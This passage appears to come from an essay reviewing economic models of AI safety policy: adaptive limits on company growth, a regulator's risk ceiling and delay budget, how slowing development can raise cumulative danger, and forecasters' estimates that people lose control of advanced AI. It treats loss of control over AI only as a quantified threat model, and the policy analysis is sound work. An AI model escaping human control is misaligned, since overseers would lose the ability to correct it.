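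Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. The government caps how much a company may expand in each period and changes the cap as evidence comes in. The rule works whatever the company privately knows, and the government never has a reason to abandon it later. Slower growth also gives legislators and safety researchers time to reduce the harm. But the model assumes that the government can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit, and it doesn't include rival countries. Nobody has measured whether real institutions can revise a limit quickly enough.

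*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single AI company. In its scenario, full automation of AI programming leads in 18 months to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. The scenario's 75 per cent chance that people lose control along the way comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator wants to keep the danger to about 1 per cent a month and can allow no more than 12 months of delay, because a rival would otherwise catch up.

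Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all of the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is only half as productive, it takes 34 months, and the regulator can't keep both promises.

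Under Gan's most successful policy, the company first uses all its computing power for safety research, then develops AI along the original path but later. Its supply of chips keeps growing in the meantime, so it can follow that path with a smaller share of them and use the rest for safety. In one version, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. These percentages rest on the forecasters' judgment. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

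Slowing development can increase the total danger. In the scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), half of the cumulative hazard behind the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe is state risk, which builds up while dangerous models are in use. The rest comes from each advance in capability and doesn't depend on speed. If development took twice as long and safety knowledge at each stage stayed the same, the state risk would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 88 per cent. The slowdown would help only if the extra time lowered the danger at every stage by more than a third. A regulator who wants a pause should therefore ask what the company will do with its existing models, as well as whether it will stop training new ones.

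A related model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best human experts, for example because an AI still under control can help align its successors. Good made a similar assumption in 1965, when he hoped that a docile machine would tell people how to keep it under control. If this assumption is wrong, the danger continues after the last month in the calculation.
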